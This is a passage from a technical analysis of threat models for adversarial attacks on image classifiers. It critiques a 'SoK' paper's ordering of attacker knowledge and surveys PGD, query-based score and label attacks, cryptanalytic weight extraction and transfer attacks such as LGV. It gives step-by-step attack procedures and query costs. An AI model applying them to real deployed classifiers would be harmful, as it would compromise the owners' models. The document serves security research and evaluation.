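Case 1(a) gives the wrong answer for data. *SoK* defines the training data as a set of labelled images. Half of that set is contained in the whole, so an oracle that returns half the training data dominates one that returns all of it. By the same rule, an oracle that returned no images would dominate both. This happens because *SoK* uses curly brackets both for a set of possible architectures, which is more informative when it is shorter because only one member is true, and for a dataset, which is more informative when it is longer because the attacker has every member. Writing datasets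 as ordered lists would avoid the reversal, since case 2(c) favours the longer list.

The rules for lists also don't let the attacker combine two items, which Lemma 1 requires because the score depends on both the parameters and the image. Under case 2(c), one item on the list [parameters, image] would have to yield the score by itself, and neither can. The proof instead gives f the whole list at once, which makes sense but doesn't match case 2(c).

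The same problem arises with training information. Suppose one attacker learns from one oracle that the defender used cross-entropy loss, and from another that the defender used Adam. A second attacker learns both facts from one oracle, as a single set of training functions. The two attackers know the same thing, but by case 2(a) the first dominates the second only if one of the two facts alone establishes both. Neither does, so Definition 8 ranks the second attacker strictly higher.

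A more serious example combines knowledge from two categories. If the training function includes every setting, including the random seed, an attacker who also has the training data could repeat the training and obtain the target model. They would need the defender's computing power and software that gives exactly the same results each time. In principle, though, this attacker has everything a white-box attacker has, and neither the item-by-item rule nor the four separate diagrams would show this.

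The ordering also depends heavily on how an author writes down an oracle's answer. *SoK* treats the scores for all classes as one element. Treating them as an ordered list, with one number per class, would also be reasonable, but then Lemma 2 would fail, because no single score shows which class scored highest.

Finally, Definition 8 compares single answers, while attackers combine many. For example, an oracle might return the labels of an image and of 100 slightly altered copies made by a public procedure. One answer from O_L can't reproduce all these labels, so O_L doesn't dominate this oracle under Definition 8. But an attacker with O_L can make the copies and get the same labels with 101 queries. With unlimited queries, the two oracles give an attacker the same information.

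For a linear classifier, the top step of the diagram disappears if the attacker gets many answers instead of one. The eleven score queries that reveal the signs of the toy classifier's weights also reveal the weights themselves, which a single answer could not do. The proof of Lemma 1 considers many queries when it argues that scores don't reveal the parameters, so it assumes a stronger attacker than the definition describes.

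### A repaired ordering

An oracle O₁ dominates an oracle O₂ if a single efficient procedure can answer any query to O₂, for every target model, by consulting O₁ as often as O₁'s budget allows. The same procedure should also work whatever the other things the oracles depend on, such as the training data and the defence. The procedure has a memory and may combine all the answers it receives.

The order of the words matters because someone has to write the procedure before the target model is chosen. The procedure therefore can't have the model's parameters built in, but it can use them together with the image, so Lemma 1 works as intended. Given the whole training set, it can return the first half, but it can't produce the second half from the first. It can also combine the facts about cross-entropy loss and Adam, and for linear classifiers it can turn eleven scores into ten weights. If the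 budgets differ, the procedure has to answer as many queries as O₂ allows without exceeding O₁'s budget.

The simulation argument still holds, since the attacker runs this procedure in place of f. The two main separations also hold. Halving the parameters of a network's last layer changes its scores but none of its labels, so no procedure can recover scores from labels for every model. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the scores, so no procedure can recover parameters from scores for every model either.

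Candidate sets need more care because an attacker who knows that the target is a ResNet-50 can't tell which wrong architectures are on another attacker's list. As a result, domination is not transitive under the printed definition. The exact architecture dominates the candidate set by case 1(b), and the candidate set dominates the number of candidates by case 1(c), because a function can count them, but the exact architecture doesn't reveal that number. Under the repaired definition, an author would have to say how the wrong candidates are chosen. If they are drawn at random from a public list, for example, the attacker who knows the exact architecture can make a similar draw and get a candidate set with the same probability distribution.

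"Efficient" also needs a concrete meaning. Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer, but a particular classifier has a fixed size, so even trying every possible setting of its parameters takes a fixed, though astronomical, number of steps. Anyone who applies the ordering to a real system should therefore state how many queries and how much computation the conversion takes.

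### Blackwell's experiments and information leakage

In statistics, David Blackwell used an ordering of this kind in 1951 to compare "experiments", meaning sources of signals whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. One experiment dominates another if a decision maker can expect to do at least as well with it in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when one can produce the second experiment's signals from the first's, possibly by adding noise, without knowing the state.

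Suppose a target has one of two architectures, with equal probability. Test A identifies the right one 90% of the time and test B 75% of the time, whichever architecture the target has. An attacker who has only test A can reverse its answer with probability 3/16. The result is then right with probability 0.9 × 13/16 + 0.1 × 3/16 = 0.75, the same as for test B. So A dominates B, meaning that it is at least as useful as B whatever the attacker wants the architecture for.

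Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a system reveals about a secret, uses the same ordering under the name "refinement". Its basic object is a channel, a table that gives the probability of each observation for each secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) defines refinement as follows. Channel D refines channel C, written C ⊑ D, if

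V_g[π ▷ C] ≥ V_g[π ▷ D] for all π and g.

Here π is the attacker's prior belief about the secret, g is the attacker's gain from each possible guess, and V_g is the expected gain after seeing the channel's output. The condition holds exactly when D is C followed by some further processing, a result that *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) calls the Coriaceous Theorem. The leakier channel is written on the left of this symbol, but on the right of ⊏.

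For tables of probabilities, further processing is matrix multiplication. The two tests above give

| | C (test A) | | × | Reversal | | = | D (test B) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First architecture | 0.9 | 0.1 | | 13/16 | 3/16 | | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second architecture | 0.1 | 0.9 | | 3/16 | 13/16 | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

This approach also measures the size of the difference. Without a test, the attacker guesses right half the time. If a right guess gains the attacker 1 and a wrong one gains nothing, test A therefore leaks 0.4 and test B leaks 0.25. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum had good reason not to measure information for neural networks. The calculation needs a prior probability for every possible set of parameters, and it's hard to see how anyone would get these probabilities.

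Definition 8 could borrow two things from these older theories. First, the processing step in a channel can't depend on the secret, which rules out a function that already contains the answer. Second, *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* notes that refinement is only a preorder, meaning that two different channels can each refine the other, until channels that always leak equally are counted as one. It then becomes a partial order. Likewise, a file of parameters and the same file in reverse order are oracles that dominate each other, so a Hasse diagram has to put them in one position.

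Definition 8 improves on both theories by requiring efficiency. For example, an oracle might return the encrypted parameters and the public key used to encrypt them. Blackwell's decision maker can work out the parameters because it has unlimited time, but a real attacker presumably can't.

The requirement that f return the exact answer is also useful when attackers have several oracles. Suppose one oracle returns the parameters scrambled with a random key as long as the parameters themselves, and another returns the key. Each answer alone is random noise, so in Blackwell's sense it's worth no more than knowing nothing, but together they reveal the parameters. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) describes a stricter condition from Brooks and colleagues (2024), under which the better source stays at least as good whatever else the decision maker may learn. Each signal from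 the better source must either reveal the state or narrow the possibilities at least as far as the other source's signal. An ordering of oracles that only matched probabilities, as the repair does for random candidate sets, would therefore be safe only if no other oracle depended on the same random choices.

The second half of Blackwell's theorem is that if one experiment can't reproduce another, the other is more useful for some decision problem. That problem need not be making adversarial examples, so it's easy to read too much into the diagrams. Halving the last layer proves that labels don't reveal scores, yet the two versions of the network misclassify exactly the same images. With unlimited queries and time, a label-only attacker could find any adversarial image by trying every image within the perturbation budget. Scores help because the attacker needs far fewer queries, but the diagram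 doesn't show how many fewer.

Lagziel and colleagues extend Blackwell's comparison to games with several players, where a public forecaster (their "oracle") tells everyone something about the state. In their example, two rock bands each choose which of two days to play, and one of the days will be stormy. If both bands learn the forecast, each expects to earn $1 million. If only the first band knows the weather, there is an equilibrium in which it expects $1.8 million and the other band expects $450,000. Public information can therefore cost a player money, because other players react to it. This complication doesn't affect the simulation argument, because the defender in the adversarial example game doesn't react to the attacker's choice of oracles. That game doesn't cover a company that replaces its model after discovering a leak.

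### The strongest attacker a protocol survives

Researchers who verify security protocols, the rules by which computers identify each other and exchange secrets, also order their attackers. *From Dolev-Yao to Strong Adaptive Corruption* (Basin and Cremers, 2009) sets out a hierarchy of attackers. The weakest is a Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network but can't break the cryptography. Stronger attackers can also reveal parts of the participants' internal state while the protocol runs. *Know Your Enemy* defines each capability as a rule, and an analyst combines rules to specify an attacker, much as an author combines oracles. The framework extends Scyther, a verification tool, to check protocols against these attackers.

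With such an ordering, an analyst can look for the strongest attacker against whom a property still holds. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (2022) mentions earlier work that did this. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) instead computes the fewest assumptions a protocol needs. In one of its examples, small enough to work out by hand, B sends A a fresh number, A signs it together with both names, and B checks the signature. B wants to be sure that A has just replied. An attacker might have A's key, B's key, or a number that B has used before.

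An attacker with A's key can forge the reply, and one who gets B to reuse a number can replay an old reply. B's key doesn't help an attacker, so of the eight possible attackers, the strongest that the protocol survives has only B's key. If A instead encrypts the reply twice, with two keys that A and B share, an attacker needs both keys to forge it. The protocol then survives an attacker with only one of the keys, so there are two strongest attackers, neither of whom dominates the other.

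Mittal and Thakkar automated this for 18 goals across ten protocols and their variants by repeatedly running a verifier to find attacks and noting which assumptions would have stopped each one. For every goal where they also used the verifier to check all combinations of assumptions, the two methods gave the same answer. Some answers show that a standard assumption is unnecessary. For example, in their simplified model of a repaired extension to the Kerberos login system, a client can authenticate the server even if the client's key has leaked, although the usual statement of the guarantee assumes that the key is secret.

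For a defended image classifier, we can likewise ask how much an attacker can know while their success rate stays below, say, 10%. Each combination of oracles is a case to check. Counting "nothing" as an option, there are ten choices for model information, eight for data and four for defences. Even if training information is only "exact" or "none", this makes 640 combinations, although some will turn out to be equivalent.

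Machine learning has no counterpart to the protocol verifier, which considers every attack possible in its model, perhaps up to some limit on the number of sessions. Researchers who test a classifier usually try a handful of attacks, and their results may not follow the ordering. Some defences come with proofs, but *SoK* describes them as impractical because they increase the computation needed to run the model by several orders of magnitude. For most classifiers, then, experiments can only rule out security at a position in the ordering, by finding an attack that succeeds there. Such an attack also rules out security at every higher position.

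## Model information: parameters, scores, labels and architecture

The ordering ranks the parameter, score and label oracles by what they reveal. It does not include how an attacker would use each one to make an adversarial image, or how many queries that would take.

### Parameters

*SoK* uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, as its worked example. The attacker starts from an image x with true label y and repeats this step:

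x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sgn( ∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y) ) )

- x^t is the image after t steps, and θ stands for the model's parameters.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast L rises as each pixel value rises.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that has left the perturbation budget back to the nearest allowed value.

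With a budget of 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because Π undoes every further step. For the ten-weight classifier introduced at the start, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, so one step with α = 0.5 gives exactly the attacker's changes in that table.

*SoK* prints x inside the gradient where it should print x^t. If the formula were taken literally, the attacker would follow the original image's gradient at every step, although in a non-linear model the gradient changes as the image does. The loss doesn't have to be the one the defender trained with. One version of PGD in *SoK* uses the difference between the scores of the wrong and right classes, which needs no training information.

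An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute all 150,528 entries of the gradient for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph with one forward and one backward pass, and sends the defender nothing until the final image.

### Scores

An attacker who sees scores can calculate L for any image but can't calculate its gradient directly. The simplest substitute is a finite difference. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the losses:

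∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Each gradient takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 queries for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 301,056 for one of 224 by 224. Ten PGD steps on the larger image would therefore take about three million queries. Raising each value and comparing the result with that for the unchanged image would nearly halve the number of queries, as in the eleven-query attack on the toy classifier.

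The method also depends on how precisely the model reports its scores, and the score oracle doesn't specify this. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, slightly changing one pixel value usually won't change the scores the attacker sees.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, describes how later attackers reduced the number of queries. Some still estimate the gradient, but change all the pixels at once in a random direction. They use two queries to measure how steeply the loss rises in that direction, then combine the results for several directions into a rough gradient.

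Random-search attacks use scores without estimating a gradient. Square Attack, one of the best known, picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if the scores show a higher loss. Each attempt takes one query, however many pixels the square contains. The attacker never learns which pixels raised the loss, but can use the change anyway. In one of the comparisons by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 2,317 queries. Estimating a single gradient by finite differences would take more queries than that, even for a 32 by 32 color image.

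### Labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has helped until the label flips. But trial queries can exceed the perturbation budget, because in the adversarial example game the budget applies only to the final image. For the toy classifier, the attacker can send inputs that are all 0 except for a single 1. The total then equals one of the weights, so the label reveals that weight's sign. Ten queries reveal all ten signs.

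Image classifiers need a longer search. Attackers often work along the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Suppose the bird service from the earlier example calls one photograph a robin and another a sparrow, and the attacker wants a robin photograph that it mislabels. A typical boundary attack goes like this:

1. The attacker blends the two photographs half and half and asks for the label. If it is "robin", the boundary lies between the blend and the sparrow, and otherwise between the blend and the robin. Eight such halvings locate the boundary to within one step on the scale from 0 to 255.
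2. The attacker sends, say, 100 copies of the image at the boundary, each with a small random change. Averaging the changes that keep the label wrong, and subtracting the average of those that bring back "robin", gives a direction that points roughly straight away from the boundary on the wrong side.
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction, and then uses another eight halvings to move back towards the original robin until just before the label changes. The result is usually closer to the robin than before.
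4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until no pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget.

Each round takes 108 queries, so the service's limit of 1,000 allows nine rounds, which may well be too few. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% with a limit of 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that see all the scores almost always succeed within the same limit.

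### Top-k scores

Many services return the k most likely classes with their scores, which is more than a label but less than a full set of scores. According to Suya and colleagues, Google's image service chooses from tens of thousands of labels and returns a few, while the company Clarifai returns at most 200. *SoK* has no oracle for this, but one would clearly fit in its ordering between the oracles for labels and full scores. An attacker with all the scores can pick out the top k, and an attacker with the top k can read off the label. The reverse is generally impossible, because the label doesn't reveal its own score and the top k don't reveal the rest.

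The upper end is an exception if the scores are probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so an attacker who sees all but one can calculate the last. For a classifier with two classes, the top score is therefore as informative as both scores. This doesn't work for raw scores, the numbers a network produces before converting them into probabilities. *SoK* uses the same oracle for probabilities and raw scores, although adding 5 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

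Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for top-k scores, so they adapted Square Attack to this setting. They tested it on targeted attacks where the attacker sees only the top class and its score. The adapted attack clearly beat the earlier one, but SignFlip, which uses only labels, mostly did better still. One difficulty is that the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class is already in the top k. The attacker therefore has to start from an image of the target class and move towards the original while keeping the target as the top class, much as a label-only attacker does. The score should help, but nobody seems to have found a good way to use it.

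### Architecture

An attacker who knows only the architecture can tell which kind of surrogate to use, but has neither the model's gradient nor its replies. A ResNet-50 with random parameters has the same architecture as a trained one, but its gradient is no use for choosing which pixels to change. Even if the attacker trained it on the defender's data, its parameters would normally differ from the defender's, because training involves random choices. The architecture also matters for an attacker with queries, because most methods for recovering a model's parameters assume that the attacker knows it.

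### Can queries yield the parameters?

An attacker can't always determine a non-linear model's exact parameters from queries, as Lemma 1 showed, but can approximate them. Researchers have produced approximations ranging from rough imitations to copies accurate to eight decimal places.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reported the first practical attack that recovered a neural network's weights directly from its outputs. The attack worked on networks with one hidden layer, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended it to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They compare the problem to breaking a cipher in which the parameters are the secret key and the queries are chosen messages, although nobody designed neural networks to resist this kind of attack.

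Both attacks rely on ReLU, a common function inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output follows a straight line until one of its neurons switches on or off, where the line bends. The bends reveal the weights. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

The neuron switches at (1, 3), where 3x₁ − x₂ = 0 and the output is 0. Raising x₁ by 0.1 gives an output of 0.6, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0, so the two outputs add up to 0.6. Doing the same with x₂ gives a sum of 0.2, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, ignoring signs. Raising and lowering both inputs together gives a sum of 0.4. This is the difference between 0.6 and 0.2, so the weights have opposite signs. If the signs matched, the sum would be 0.8.

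In this small network, the output is flat on one side of the bend, so the attacker can tell which of the two weights is positive. In a larger network, other neurons add their own slopes, so the attacker has to do extra work to find the side on which the neuron is active. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its effect and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed 2^21.5 queries, or about 3 million, to copy a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output, which has 100,480 parameters. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−24.7, or about 0.00000004. According to their table, the 2019 attack needed fewer queries on this network, 2^20.2 or about 1.2 million, but was less precise, and its copy's output could be off by as much as 34. The 100-fold reduction in queries that they report over earlier work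 refers to a different attack on deeper networks.

The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker

- knows the architecture,
- can send any numbers as inputs,
- sees the full output, with nothing rounded or left out, and
- faces a network that uses only ReLU and calculates with 64-bit numbers.

The network also has a single output, but Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov regard only ReLU as essential. The number of queries grows moderately with the size of the network, but the computing time can grow exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presented an attack that runs in polynomial time.

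### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't observe bends in a ReLU network's output, but can find bends in its decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can locate the boundary by binary search, follow it to a bend, and measure its direction on each side. Each bend gives partial information about one neuron's weights, and combining several bends for the same neuron gives the rest.

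*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that can in theory recover an equivalent network from labels alone. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. But *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that its running time is exponential, so it would not be as fast on much larger networks.

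In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published a polynomial-time extraction attack that they claimed needs only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the 2025 experiments on trained networks used the networks' internal values to find out on which side of a bend each neuron is active. That step therefore relied on the parameter oracle. A later version ran the whole attack from labels, but on an artificial network whose weights were specially chosen rather than trained.

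Ito and colleagues then ran a complete label-only attack on trained networks with 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The attack needed about 265,000 queries per bend, and it collected 20,000 bends for the networks with four hidden layers and 400,000 for those with six.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
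| *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* | scores | 128 | 100,480 | 1.2 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | scores | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | scores | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | labels | 16, 16, 16, 16 | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | labels | six layers of 16 | about 14,100 | 106 billion |

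At a thousand queries per second, one of the label-only attacks would take about two months and the other more than three years. Both also assume a known architecture, unrestricted inputs, high-precision arithmetic and a fully connected ReLU network, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, and the networks were trained to classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The attack also didn't have to recover neurons that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs. Some of those neurons may be active more often on real pictures, so agreement on real pictures could be lower. An attacker who wants adversarial examples would need to test the copies on slightly altered pictures.

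### Is an equivalent network enough?

All these attacks recover the parameters only "up to symmetries", meaning changes to the parameters that don't affect the network's outputs. One symmetry is swapping hidden units, described in the discussion of Lemma 1, which allows about 21 trillion orders for a layer of 16 neurons, and another is rescaling. In the small network above, the attacker finds that the outer weight times the inner weights gives 6 and −2. The outer weight could be 2 with inner weights 3 and −1, or 1 with inner weights 6 and −2. Both networks give the same output for every input, so no query can distinguish them.

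An attacker who wants adversarial examples doesn't need the defender's exact parameters, because functionally equivalent networks, which always give the same scores, also have the same gradient with respect to the image. The exact parameters would matter for a different attack, in which someone tampers with the numbers in the defender's memory.

With labels alone, the attacker also can't detect the same function added to every score or, as with the halved last layer, a positive number that multiplies them all. Neither affects PGD on the difference between two scores, because the added function cancels out and the multiplication changes the length of the gradient but none of its signs. With cross-entropy loss, however, multiplying the scores can change the direction of the gradient when there are more than two classes.

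An imperfect copy of the target model can be enough. An attacker can make several adversarial images on a copy that agrees with the target 98% of the time, test each with one query to the target, and submit one that works.

Some networks resist extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes networks with 3k hidden neurons (where k is an integer) whose output is 0 except on a tiny part of the input space. If each input can take 256 values, finding that part can take about 256^k queries, or about 17 million for k = 3. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such networks, but their existence means that no method can efficiently extract every network.

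### How far white-box and black-box merge

For linear classifiers, access to scores is equivalent to access to parameters, since eleven score queries give the toy classifier's weights. The two are also nearly equivalent for small, fully connected ReLU networks that return precise scores and accept any input. With a few million queries, an attacker can obtain a copy of such a network that works as well as the original for making adversarial examples. If the network returns only labels, the result holds for much smaller networks and takes billions of queries.

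ResNet-50, a modern image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, roughly 250 times as many as the largest network in the table. It also uses convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* says that its method works unmodified on convolutional networks, because one can rewrite them as fully connected networks. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that attacks of this kind don't apply to its own larger convolutional models, which calculate with 16-bit numbers. With that little precision, rounding can hide the small differences the attacker has to measure. A service that accepts only ordinary image files also limits how finely the attacker can vary the input, since pixel values in those files are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

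Researchers are trying to remove some of the assumptions about what the attacker knows. Judging by its title, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) presents an attack on convolutional networks that doesn't require a known architecture. But the distinction between knowing a model's parameters and being able to query it still matters in practice for large image classifiers.

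Even where extraction works, it may not be worthwhile. If Square Attack needs about 2,300 queries per image, the 3 million queries used to extract a very small network would be enough to make about 1,300 adversarial images. This comparison favours extraction, because a larger network would probably take more queries to extract. Extraction makes sense for an attacker who wants many images, or who can send queries now but not later.

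### Bits leaked per query

The ordering says that scores reveal more than labels, but not how much more. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to measure this for language models. They call the attacker's unknown T and the model's reply Z. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. If I_max is the most that any query can leak, and the attacker accepts an error probability of ε, their main theorem says that the number of queries N must satisfy

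N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

The theorem can't be right as stated. Suppose T is the answer to a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely, and the model always replies truthfully. One query leaks one bit and leaves no error, but the theorem requires ten queries for ε = 0.001. It also fails when the replies are unreliable. If each reply is independently right 90% of the time, it leaks about 0.53 bits, so the theorem requires nineteen queries, but a majority vote over nine replies is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

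The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality implies that the total leakage is at least the initial uncertainty about T minus a term that depends on the error. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this term is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that the leakage is larger than log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

They also give a version for an unknown with K possible values, which is sound if the values are equally likely and I is the most that any query can leak:

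N ≥ [ (1 − ε) · log₂K − 1 ] / I

For large K, this implies the simpler formula. With ε = 0.01, for example, K has to be at least about 210.

Suppose the attacker knows that each of the toy classifier's ten weights is +1 or −1, considers all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and accepts a 1% chance of error. The numerator in the sound version is then 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9.

| The classifier returns | Most bits per reply | Queries needed according to the bound | Queries that suffice |
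|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Probability, rounded to two decimals | 6.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability in full | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With the full probability, the attacker needs only one query. The attacker sends the inputs 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 5.12, each double the one before. Every combination of signs gives a different total, so the attacker can work out all ten signs from the probability. With rounding, the attacker can find five signs at a time by sending 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 for those inputs and 0 for the others, which takes two queries in total. If the model returns only the label, the attacker needs ten queries.

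Kaneko and Baldwin also measured how many queries attackers needed against seven language models that disclosed different amounts of information. The abstract gives about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answer, about a hundred when they also saw the scores for each word, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. The claim in the results section is more cautious, that showing both the scores and the reasoning reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

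Doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries when attackers adapted their queries to earlier replies. This relationship largely disappeared for attackers who didn't adapt, presumably because they made little use of what the model disclosed. These measurements are useful, but they don't make the theorem hold, and the numbers can't be applied to image classifiers.

Even the sound bound gives only a minimum number of queries, which may be far below what any known attack needs. The smaller networks that Ito and colleagues extracted have about 13,500 parameters, or roughly 870,000 bits at 64 bits each. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so the bound would be about 260,000 queries if every setting of the parameters were equally likely. Their attack used 5.3 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

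## Training data and training procedure: the transferable threat model

An attacker who has neither the target model's parameters nor its replies can still use information about how the defender made it. This is the transferable threat model. *SoK* most often describes such an attacker with three oracles, for a set of possible architectures, the training data and the training function. Adding the two oracles for taking part in the adversarial example game gives

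O = {O_SPA, O_D, O_Train, O_X, O_Dist}

This transferable attacker lacks O_M, O_S and O_L, the oracles for parameters, scores and labels. Other transferable attackers have O_A instead of O_SPA, use a different data oracle, or know only some facts about the training.

### From surrogate to submission

Suppose the company with the bird service no longer allows trial queries. An attacker who wants it to mislabel a robin would go through these steps:

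1. Choose an architecture for the surrogate with O_SPA or O_A. If the target has one of four architectures, the attacker can train a surrogate for each.
2. Get labelled images from O_D, O_D′ or O_E.
3. Train the surrogate with the procedure from O_Train. If the attacker has only O_Ti, they choose the remaining settings themselves.
4. Get the robin photograph and its label from O_X.
5. Run PGD or another white-box attack on the surrogate. This step needs no oracle, because the attacker already has the surrogate's parameters.
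6. Check the altered photograph with the distinguisher from O_Dist.
7. Submit it.

Without trial queries, the attacker has to pick one altered robin and gets no feedback before submitting it.

*SoK* is inconsistent about this. Its worked example includes PGD computed on an independently trained copy of the target and lists the target's scores among the information used, but that attack follows the steps above and needs no scores.

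### The defender's images, similar images and other images

Say the company trained its model on 50,000 photographs that wardens took in its own nature reserves. O_D returns those photographs with their labels. O_D′ returns photographs that the same wardens took in the same reserves but the company didn't use for training. O_E returns labelled images from anywhere else, such as photographs of cars.

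A surrogate trained on the output of O_D learns from the same examples as the target, including any wrong labels. One trained on the output of O_D′ learns the same species against the same kinds of background, but from different examples. One trained on photographs of cars has no output for "robin", so the attacker can't raise the loss for that label and needs a different objective.

O_E covers a very wide range. A public collection of bird photographs from another continent belongs under O_E along with the cars, because it also comes from a different distribution, but it would probably make a much better surrogate than they would.

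The training oracles differ in a similar way. O_Train would reveal even the company's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, while O_Ti might reveal only the loss.

### LGV: forty surrogates from one model

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), short for "large geometric vicinity", turned one trained model into forty surrogates. The attacker takes a trained ResNet-50 and trains it for ten more passes through the training images, saving its parameters four times per pass. A constant, high learning rate keeps the network from converging. The attacker then runs a 50-step attack much like PGD, computing the gradient at each step on a different saved version until all forty have been used. Apart from the extra training, the attack takes about as much computation as 50 steps on a single model.

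The tests used photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Gubri and colleagues chose 2,000 test images that all eight target models classified correctly, so every error was due to the attack. They allowed each pixel value to change by 4/255 of its range. (Fenaux and Kerschbaum write that LGV doesn't specify its budget, but the appendix does.) These are the success rates against four of the targets, in percent:

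| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Copies with random noise added to the parameters | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| One model with the average parameters of the forty versions | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| All forty versions (LGV) | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

Random noise helped a little, so variety alone explains only a small part of the improvement. Gubri and colleagues also recorded how the forty versions differed from their average, and added these differences to the average from another training run. This beat random noise by 8.6 percentage points on average, but was 7.5 points worse than using that run's own differences. Separately trained networks therefore partly share the useful directions.

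A less accurate classifier can evidently be a better surrogate. The forty versions together classified 70.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original model.

### Adversarial Example Games: a generator against a class of classifiers

In *Adversarial Example Games*, the attacker trains two networks against each other. One is a classifier f from a class F to which the target is supposed to belong. The other is a generator g, which takes an image x, its label y and a random choice z, and returns an altered image within the perturbation budget. The attacker looks for

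max over g, min over f in F, of  E[ ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ] + λ · E[ ℓ(f(x_r), y_r) ]

The first term is the classifier's average loss on altered images. Training adjusts the generator to raise this loss and the classifier to lower it. The second term, weighted by λ, is the classifier's loss on ordinary images x_r from a reference dataset, and it keeps the classifier similar to one that a defender would use. After training, the attacker needs only the generator, which alters a new image in a single pass.

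The class F works like a candidate set in the oracle framework. It can contain all DenseNets, or the attacker can use facts about the data or the training method to narrow it until only the target remains. If F shrinks, the minimum covers fewer classifiers, so the loss that the best generator can guarantee stays the same or rises. This agrees with the rule that a smaller candidate set is more informative.

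For linear classifiers with labels +1 and −1, the best generator has a simple form:

g(x, y) = x − y · ε · sgn(w\*)

Here w\* is the weight vector of the linear classifier that best withstands such changes. The attack is the same as the one on the ten-weight classifier, except that it uses w\* in place of the target's weights, which the attacker doesn't know. The proof that the game has an equilibrium covers linear classifiers but not neural networks with a fixed architecture, such as those in the experiments.

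In one experiment, the attacker trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked other ResNet-18s, each trained on a different set of 10,000 images. The generator succeeded 87.0% of the time. The best of four simpler attacks, which randomly resizes the image at each step, reached 84.0%. On handwritten digits, both reached 89.5%. The generator did worse when the attacker's classifier was a Wide ResNet and the targets were VGG-16s. It fooled them only 40.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the resizing attack, but a revised version reached 86.2%.

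### Beyond ImageNet Attack: other people's images

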